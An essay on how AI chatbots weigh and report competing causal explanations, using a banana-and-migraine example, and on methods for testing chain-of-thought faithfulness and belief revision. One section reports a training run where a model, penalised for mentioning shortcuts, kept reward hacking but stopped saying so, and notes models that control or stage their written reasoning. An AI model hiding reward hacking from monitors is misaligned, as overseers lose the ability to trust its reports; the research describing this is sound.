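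An alternative below the threshold can still deserve a mention if the reader can easily test it. If there is a 5 percent chance that bananas are to blame, knowing for certain would be worth up to 0.05 × 9.6 = 0.48 units per breakfast, about half the pleasure of a banana. Cheryl has breakfast every day, so a month of coin tosses is worthwhile. If the chance is only 0.1 percent, the test probably isn't worth the trouble.

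A reply should therefore give a single explanation only when no alternative is likely enough to change what the reader does and none is worth testing. The 2025 Model Spec has a similar rule of thumb, which is to mention uncertainty when it "would (or should) influence the user's behavior", and more readily when a mistake would have serious consequences. A reply can leave out alternatives even when the evidence for one explanation isn't overwhelming. If Cheryl asks only how likely a migraine is on an ordinary banana day, both explanations give 65 percent, so she doesn't need to hear about either.

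A chatbot often lacks information about how much the reader stands to lose. It can ask her or state the assumption behind its advice. OpenAI recommends both when a request leaves something important unclear.

### Disagreement about causes and about values

People can agree completely about causes and still want different things. Suppose Cheryl and a friend with an identical record both put the chance that bananas are to blame at 10 percent. For Cheryl, eating bananas and giving them up are nearly tied. Her friend considers a migraine only as bad as two bananas are good, so the friend should keep eating them. They disagree about how much a headache matters, which a coin toss wouldn't settle.

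Public questions usually mix disagreements about effects with disagreements about values. One example in the 2025 Model Spec is whether to raise taxes on the wealthy. The approved reply says that higher taxes would pay for public services and that supporters consider them fair, then that opponents expect investment to fall and capital to leave. It ends by saying that the decision involves revenue, economic effects and values.

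As a report on causes, this reply has the same weakness as Cheryl's poor one. It only attributes to one side the claim that a given tax rise would drive capital abroad, even though that is a causal question with better and worse evidence. Whether the tax is fair is a question of values. OpenAI already wants its models to follow the evidence on factual questions and generally to describe the range of views on moral ones without taking a stance. A better reply would follow both rules by estimating how much investment and revenue would change, explaining where economists' causal models differ, and then pointing out which values would make someone accept or reject the result.

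If the reply doesn't separate factual disagreements from disagreements about values, a reader may assume that an economic forecast is a matter of taste, or expect more data to settle a dispute about fairness.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain of. The revision drops most of the detailed style guidance but keeps objectivity as a default. Users can explicitly request a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one just because it guesses they would like to hear it. If Cheryl writes that she is sure bananas are the problem, the chatbot should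 still report a 10 percent probability that they are.

OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, puts more emphasis on good judgment in situations that instructions don't cover. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), quotes a passage on how far that judgment should go. According to the passage, a model should consider how the user might respond to "relevant information, overlooked consequences" or a chance to think further, and may raise these points. It should not treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as a decision already made. For Cheryl, this means the model should point out the explanation she has missed and let her decide about breakfast.

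Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. That criticism applies to causal advice, where the easy cases are questions with only one reasonable answer and questions where the evidence is evenly split. A model needs more help when an explanation is probably wrong but would change the decision if it were right, as in Cheryl's case.

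Anthropic's counterpart to OpenAI's Model Spec is its constitution for Claude. Mowshowitz describes the constitution as emphasising character and virtue, and the Spec as consisting of principles and rules of action, and thinks the October revision widened the contrast. It is easy to check a reply against a rule such as "give attention in proportion to the evidence", but a model can follow the rule and still leave out the one observation that would help. A model disposed to help the reader understand might include that observation without a rule, but this disposition is much harder to check. Neither document guarantees how a model will behave, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

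### Whether the weighing produced the answer

A reply can have every part of a good report and still misrepresent how the model reached its advice, because the model may have settled on the advice first and then written probabilities to match. Readers can rarely check this, because many products hide the chain of thought. According to the 2025 Model Spec, users may see only a summary of it, partly because it can contain unsuitable content and partly for competitive reasons.

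The evidence is mixed. Olmo 3 is less accurate on hard tasks when it answers without a chain of thought, which suggests that the written steps contribute to its answers. But in the small sample that Chai and colleagues examined, errors in the reasoning made little difference to whether a forecast was right, which is hard to explain if the written argument determined the forecast.

Training can widen the gap between what a model writes and what it does. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The shortcuts were cases of reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by exploiting a flaw in the task or the grading. The run was small and was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the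 results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

| | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions | up 26% |
| Words about shortcuts in its reasoning | down 61% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mentioning them | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Those the model took silently would have risen from 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the model by its vocabulary would have seen a large improvement while its behaviour got worse. In a comparable run without access to the model's reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly level, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall. Dragan and Popa use the episode to illustrate why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

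A reward for displaying several views could fail in the same way as Google's penalty, which removed words about shortcuts but not the shortcuts themselves. The model could learn to add paragraphs about second explanations without changing its advice. Both scores depend on the text, which may be easier to change than the decision. This is an analogy from one small run, but it applies directly to training in which a judge gives credit for mentioning competing scenarios.

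Some models are also good at controlling what they write while they reason. Cheng reports that in October 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro still showed more of this control than any current model on a benchmark called CoTControl. Nobody knew this when Google released the model because the benchmark didn't exist yet. This control doesn't prove that a model stages a debate it has already decided, but it makes a convincing debate weaker evidence of a real one.

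A developer could score only the report's predictions and not its reasoning. In the good reply to Cheryl, the probabilities imply a migraine risk of about 30 percent on days when the coin makes her eat a banana, and she can test that figure with her coin tosses. Scoring predictions would reward accurate weights but not necessarily honest reasoning, since rewarding outcomes can also make the written argument incoherent.

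Whether the weighing affects the advice depends on whether the causal structure is a chain or a fork. In the chain, the evidence leads to the written probabilities, and those lead to the advice. In the fork, the evidence gives the model an early leaning, which produces both the probabilities and the advice. The probabilities and the advice will usually agree in either case, so reading more replies can't show which explanation is right.

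A researcher with access to the chain of thought can test whether the model's written probabilities affect its advice by editing them. If the model attributes a person's migraines to "80 percent potassium deficiency, 10 percent bananas", the researcher could swap the two numbers and let the model continue. If the probabilities matter, the advice should switch to giving up bananas. If the advice stays the same, the probabilities probably didn't affect it. A switch is harder to interpret, because the model may simply be following the edited text, even if it would have ignored probabilities it wrote itself. The researcher should therefore also change the evidence, for example by adding a blood test that shows normal potassium before breakfast on migraine days, and check that the probabilities and the advice both change.

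## Measuring whether the judgments are better

A model that writes out several explanations may judge no better than one that writes a single explanation, and readers can't tell from the replies alone which judges better. Cheryl could follow one chatbot's advice for a year and another's the next, but one person has too few migraines to distinguish good advice from luck. A development team can compare two versions of a model on hundreds of questions, provided it sets the terms of the comparison before seeing any results.

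### Setting up a fair comparison

Both versions should start from the same base model. If the team is testing prompts, only the instructions should differ. If it is testing training, both versions should get the same questions and the same number of training steps. Each version should also be trained several times, because results can vary between runs of the same recipe.

Both versions also need the same computing budget for each question. If three explanations take 3,000 tokens and one takes 1,000, the single-explanation version should make three attempts and average the probabilities. Averaging alone improves forecasts. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.3 and a model's forecasts scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.15. The scatter adds 0.0225 to the expected Brier score of one forecast, but only 0.0075 to that of the average of three. If only the version with rival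 explanations got the extra tokens, a team could mistake this gain of 0.015 for a benefit of those explanations.

A third version can help identify the cause of any real gain. It writes three arguments for one explanation, matching the length and layout of the version that writes three rival explanations. If it does just as well as that version, the gain comes from the extra writing.

Althoubi notes that comparing a model with and without reasoning is valid only if the model answers at similar rates in both modes. That applies here too, because a version that writes longer replies is more likely to hit the length limit on hard questions, and leaving out unanswered questions would remove its hardest cases. On yes-or-no questions, the team can score a missing probability as 0.5, then check whether handling it differently changes the conclusion.

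The question set should include computer-generated problems with a hidden causal model and forecasts of events that haven't happened yet. It should also include cases in which the evidence clearly favours one explanation, to catch a version of the model that always lists two causes.

### Six measures

| Measure | What a good score shows | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The chosen answer is usually right | Whether the model considered another |
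| Coverage | The reply contains the explanations that fit | Whether the model weighed them |
| Calibration | Stated probabilities match how often things prove true | Whether the model used the details of the case |
| Predictions about interventions | The model can predict the effects of an action | Which explanation it used, if two predict the same effects |
| Choice of tests | The model asks for evidence that separates the explanations | Whether it will use the result |
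| Revision | New evidence changes its probabilities by the right amount | Whether the right explanation was on its list |

Accuracy is the easiest measure to compute and the least informative here. Among patients whose records look like Cheryl's, a version of the model that always names a deficiency and one that correctly weighs deficiency, poor sleep and bananas will both answer "deficiency", so their accuracy will be the same. An answer key with only one explanation per question can also mark good alternatives wrong. *GEAR* (2025) describes a check on 17,835 hypotheses that fitted the first few observations in a set of puzzles, and some still fitted after four more.

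Measuring coverage requires a complete list of the explanations that fit the evidence, which a program can compile only for small generated problems. The program should count two explanations as different only if they predict different results for some intervention, so that a model can't raise its score by rewording an explanation. A model can also raise its coverage by listing more explanations, so the team should report what share of the model's explanations fit the evidence.

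*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides calibration into confidence, the probability that a particular answer is right, and uncertainty, the spread of belief over all the answers. Where several answers are valid, Hu and colleagues suggest comparing the model's sampled answers with a reference distribution, which for Cheryl's group of patients would be 50, 30 and 20 percent. The team should also score the probabilities the model states, because they can differ from how often it gives each answer. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that a model can correctly repeat that a coin lands heads 70 percent of the time and still produce heads at a different rate. When the model lists several answers, the team should also check set-level calibration, because the confidences can add up to one even when the right answer is missing from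 the list.

Predictions about interventions come closest to measuring causal models directly. But CausaLab scored predictions and causal graphs separately and showed that a model can predict well even when its graph is missing many arrows. In a generated problem the true probability is known, so the team can compare the prediction with that rather than with a single outcome, which depends partly on chance. If Cheryl's fork is the true model, her migraine risk on a day when the coin makes her eat a banana is 26 percent. A reply of 30 percent is nearly right and a reply of 65 percent is badly wrong, even if she gets a migraine that day.

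A program can score a requested test by how much information it is expected to provide, giving credit for the coin toss but not for a diary of ordinary breakfasts. The score should depend on the test a model chooses, not on its stated aim. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five models choose batches of experiments from seven datasets with known results. The models' reasoning mentioned exploration 92% of the time, but a stronger stated intention to explore was not associated with newer or rarer choices. The models mostly picked experiments close to those already listed in the prompt, even when told to consider every candidate.

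A test of revision needs evidence that should lower a probability as well as evidence that should raise it. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) uses generated conversations about invented things, such as a "Kitylu", so that models can't answer from memory. Each turn adds one fact, and a program works out whether a claim still holds. On one of the two main kinds of problem, nearly all of the nine models did better when the new fact supported their current answer than when it defeated it. Several correctly labelled a fact as weakening the claim but still kept the claim, an error that a test would not detect if it scored only how models described the evidence.

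### A consistency test for changes of mind

A team can also test revision without knowing the right answer. A rational reasoner's present probability equals the average of the probabilities it expects to hold later. Suppose Cheryl gives the fork a probability of 0.5, and the coin makes her eat a banana. By her own beliefs, the chance of a migraine is 0.455. A migraine would lower the fork's probability to 0.286, and a day without one would raise it to 0.679. The average is

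0.455 × 0.286 + 0.545 × 0.679 = 0.5.

She can expect her probability to change, but not to rise or fall on average. If she expected a rise or a fall, she should have adjusted it already. A sequence of probabilities with this property is a martingale.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a measure of entrenchment, the tendency of a belief to drift further towards the first opinion. Over many questions, they fit the line

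change in probability = a + M × earlier probability.

The slope M is the martingale score, which should be zero for a rational reasoner. A positive score means that high probabilities tend to rise relative to low ones. With a score of 0.1, a belief that starts at 0.8 gains 0.06 on average relative to one that starts at 0.2. A negative score means that high probabilities tend to fall relative to low ones, a sign of overreaction to new evidence.

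The study tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on three kinds of question: forecasts, debates from a forum where people invite others to change their minds, and decisions on whether a conference should accept a paper. Each model reasoned alone or debated a copy of itself, under three prompts. GPT-4o read the reasoning and estimated the model's belief at each step.

When models reasoned alone, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and question type had positive scores. Scores averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for the forum debates. Each figure covers a single reasoning step, so the drift can build up over a long chain. A prompt that encouraged critical thinking barely helped: the average was 0.072, compared with 0.075 without a prompt. In debates about forecasts, no combination showed reliable drift in either direction.

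Setups with scores further from zero also had worse Brier scores on forecasts, which suggests that the first score measures something that matters. He and colleagues did not establish the same link for paper decisions, where reviewers' verdicts are a noisy measure of quality.

The martingale score can be misleading. A model that ignores all evidence never changes its probabilities, so it gets a perfect score of zero. A model can also get a positive score by improving its estimates. Suppose it first gives 0.6 to claims that are true 80 percent of the time and 0.4 to claims that are true 20 percent of the time, then corrects these figures to 0.8 and 0.2. Its average Brier score improves from 0.20 to 0.16, but its martingale score is 2, which looks like extreme entrenchment even though the fault was in its first estimates. A team should therefore report the Brier score before and after the reasoning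 alongside the martingale score.

Errors in reading a model's beliefs bias the score downwards. If the judge's first reading is too high by chance, the next will usually be lower, which looks like a retreat. When true beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the readings have independent errors of 0.1, a perfectly rational reasoner scores about −0.2. Akke and colleagues correct for this bias with a third, earlier reading, whose error is unrelated to the errors in the other two. On a simulated rational reasoner, the uncorrected score was −0.035 and the corrected one was close to zero.

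This bias can't explain the positive scores in the 2025 study, since it pushes scores in the opposite direction. The bias matters more for findings of overreaction. Even after the correction, Akke and colleagues found that all five models overreacted to experimental results, with first updates about three times as large as later ones. The results probably differ because models in the 2025 study received no new evidence while reasoning, whereas those in Akke and colleagues' study received real measurements at every step. A team should test both situations.

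Training can reduce inconsistency. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a model answer the same multiple-choice question many times in one reply. Its answer probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers, although it had received no new information, and then settled. Fine-tuning that penalised the drift greatly reduced it without lowering accuracy. A team that trains on consistency should separately test whether the model still updates on real evidence, because a model could satisfy the penalty by becoming less responsive to evidence.

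### The same answer with a different response to evidence

Two models can give the same probability and still respond very differently to the next observation. Someone who has seen one head in two tosses of an unfamiliar coin and someone who has seen twenty in forty should both expect heads half the time. If the next toss is a head, the first should move to 0.60 and the second only to 0.51. (Both start out treating every possible bias of the coin as equally likely.)

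In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models track how much evidence supports an estimate. They gave nine open models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, either a full record of 64 coin tosses or a summary of how many were heads and tails. For six of the models, they selected cases in which the record and the summary had led to nearly the same estimate, then added the same 16 tosses to both. A rational observer would revise both estimates equally. In five of the six models, one estimate moved 1.6 to 2.5 times as far as the other. The estimate based on the summary moved further in four of these models, and the estimate based on the record moved further in one.

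The researchers also calculated how many new tosses each estimate was worth, which should have been 64. Across the nine models, it was 20 to 53 with the record and 9 to 151 with the summary, and larger models were no closer to 64. For example, if 4 of the 16 new tosses are heads, an estimate of 0.5 should fall to 0.45, but it falls to 0.34 if it is worth 9 tosses and only to 0.48 if it is worth 151.

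When three of the models reasoned first, they wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. The record and the summary were then worth 58 to 67 tosses. The models' answers followed the written total even when they had miscounted. A simple remedy for Cheryl's chatbot may therefore be to record the number of coin-toss mornings behind its 80 percent along with the percentage.

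The experiment concerned the bias of a coin, but a team can easily adapt it to a choice between causal models. The team selects cases in which the two versions of its model give the fork the same probability, adds the same ten mornings of coin tosses, and compares how much each version changes its probability with the change Bayes' rule requires. A version that only imitates a balanced report could give the same initial probability as the other version but update it incorrectly.

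### Removing one explanation

The alternatives in a reply may have no influence on its advice. In an example from *Reasoning Theater* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 worked through all four options of a question three times, but a readout of its internal activity indicated the same option with more than 90% confidence throughout.

The removal test deletes or replaces one explanation in the model's reasoning and checks whether the answer changes as it should. Suppose a model's reasoning gives an 80 percent chance that the deficiency causes the migraines and a 20 percent chance that bananas do. Giving up bananas is then the better choice, because migraines are much worse than going without bananas.

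| Edit to the reasoning | Correct advice | Migraine risk when the coin makes her eat a banana |
|---|---|---|
| None | Give them up | 34% |
| Reword the banana explanation | Give them up | 34% |
| Delete it and give the deficiency 100 percent | Keep eating them | 26% |
| Replace it with poor sleep causing both the migraines and the craving | Keep eating them | 26% |

The reworded version is a placebo. If rewording changes the advice as often as deletion does, the model is responding to the edit itself. The placebo should keep words such as "clearly" and "perhaps", because *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) links changes in a model's confidence to such words and not to the length of its reasoning.

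In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 12 models, using tasks where a fixed rule links the intermediate steps to the answer. In one task, a model fills in a marking checklist and then gives a grade, so a change to the checklist implies exactly one new grade. On three of the four tasks, the share of cases in which the answer matched the steps fell by an average of about 18 to 23 percentage points when the answer also had to match the steps after the researchers edited them.

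The largest drop was in predicting a program's output. Qwen3-235B's answer matched its own written steps 74% of the time, but matched both the original and the edited steps only 16% of the time. The model could presumably work out the output directly from the program. Similarly, a model that still has Cheryl's question in its context could generate the banana explanation again after someone deletes it. The team should therefore run the test once with an immediate answer and once with further reasoning, and count how often the deleted explanation returns. The models in this study had no extended reasoning, so newer ones may behave differently.

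Editing the text of a reasoning step can also overstate the step's influence on the answer. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) compared text edits with changes to the model's internal activity at the words that state the step, which leave the visible text unchanged. Either kind of change counted as a success only if the model switched to the specific new answer that the change implied. For Qwen3-4B on simple lookup tasks, 88.2% of text edits and 76.9% of internal changes succeeded. On the easiest tasks, the gap was 20 percentage points.

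These figures cover only runs that originally gave the right answer in the right format, which were fewer than half of the runs for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) recommends scoring every run. Wrong answers matter especially here because a model that settled on the wrong cause too early is most likely to have ignored its own alternatives.

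Tests of a model's internal activity can also reveal competing structures that never appear in its text. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B sequences of words drawn from two layouts, a grid and a ring, in which each word could be followed only by one of its neighbours. When the sequences mixed the two layouts equally, the researchers could recover both at the same time from separate parts of the model's internal activity. Changing that activity shifted the model's next word towards one layout or the other. The layouts are not causal models, but the result shows that a model can represent two competing structures at once, even though it writes one word at a time.

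A model can pass the removal test and still revise its judgments badly. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) reports that how much a model's reasoning influences its answer does not show whether the model will follow new evidence that contradicts the reasoning, so the team needs to test revision as well as removal.

### How many questions the team needs

The team should calculate the number of questions before it starts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends giving both versions the same questions and analysing the difference between their scores on each one. Suppose these differences have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the team wants to detect an average Brier improvement of 0.01. It needs about

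(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 ÷ 0.01)² = 784 questions.

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent when there is no difference. The 0.84 gives 80 percent power, so the test would detect a real improvement of 0.01 four times out of five. Detecting an improvement of 0.005 would take four times as many questions. With 100 questions, the smallest improvement the test could detect this reliably would be 0.028.

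Pairing greatly reduces the number of questions needed. If the versions answered separate sets and each version's scores had a standard deviation of 0.2, each set would need about 6,270 questions.

The calculation assumes independent questions, but forecasts about the same election tend to succeed or fail together. Miller found that accounting for the grouping of questions by passage tripled the standard error on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. If each event supplies four questions and their score differences have a correlation of 0.5, the team needs 784 × 2.5 = 1,960 questions. Rewording a question adds even less information than asking a new one about the same event. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

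Scoring several answers to each question can reduce the number of questions needed. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that differences between two models usually vary more because of randomness in their answers than because of the choice of questions. On a programming test with 164 problems, pairing the models' results by problem and averaging over repeated answers cut the smallest detectable difference from 11 percentage points to between 2 and 4. If three quarters of the variance in the example above came from random answers, scoring five answers per question would reduce the number of questions needed from 784 to about 314. The team should average the five scores, not the five probabilities, because averaging the probabilities would change the forecast it is testing.

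Using six measures also makes a false positive more likely. If the measures were independent and there was no real difference, at least one would be statistically significant at the 5 percent level 26 percent of the time. The team should name its main measure in advance and adjust the others for the number of tests. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) made such an adjustment to a public ranking of nine models, and three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were no longer statistically significant.

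### Results that look better than they are

A forecasting test can leak its answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) shows that a search for "wuhan" restricted to dates before December 2018 still prominently features the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only after the pandemic began. Even a faint hint can distort a score. If a model would have given a probability of 0.4 to an event that happened, its Brier score without the hint is 0.36. A hint that moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 0.7, improves the score to 0.09. More generally, half the leaked signal yields three quarters of the full benefit (Zhang and Stadie, *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, 2026).

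The usual check for whether a model has already seen the answers compares its scores on events before and after its training data ends. Zhang and Stadie show that this check is unreliable, because a model also has legitimate knowledge that fades with time. They split questions by date for five leading models, using only events after the training data ended, and four still appeared to have seen the answers.

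Using the same base model for both versions doesn't remove the problem. If both have memorized the outcome, the measured difference between them will be smaller than the real one. If writing three explanations retrieves more memorized information than writing one, the version that writes three gains an unfair advantage. The safest course is to collect forecasts before the events happen.

Language models are convenient graders, but they may give high scores to replies that only look balanced. The team can check for this by having the grader score deliberately flawed replies. One could give the banana explanation three times in different words, and another could give two explanations equal weight after a year of coin tosses has ruled one out. If the grader scores either as highly as a sound report, its scores are useless for this purpose. Agreement between two graders is weak evidence that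 they are right, since they may share the same bias. Where possible, a program should score the stated probabilities and predictions instead.

An average can improve even as results on some questions get worse, as when voting raised average accuracy but lowered it on most questions. Suppose that asking for several explanations improves the Brier score by 0.03 on the 60 percent of questions where the evidence leaves the answer open, and worsens it by 0.02 on the 40 percent where the evidence is clear. The average score still improves by 0.01. Akke and colleagues found that giving models the chemical background to a problem helped on average, but on some datasets the models did worse than when the same problem appeared as a meaningless puzzle.

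The team should therefore sort the questions into open and clear cases beforehand and report the two groups separately. If it sorted them by the results, it would always find some questions that seemed to have suffered by chance alone. In this example, about 314 of the 784 questions would be clear, which is more than the 196 needed to detect a loss of 0.02. If the loss is real, the team could ask for several explanations only when the evidence is open. It would then have to show that the model can recognise those questions, because Cheryl's message won't be labelled as open or clear.
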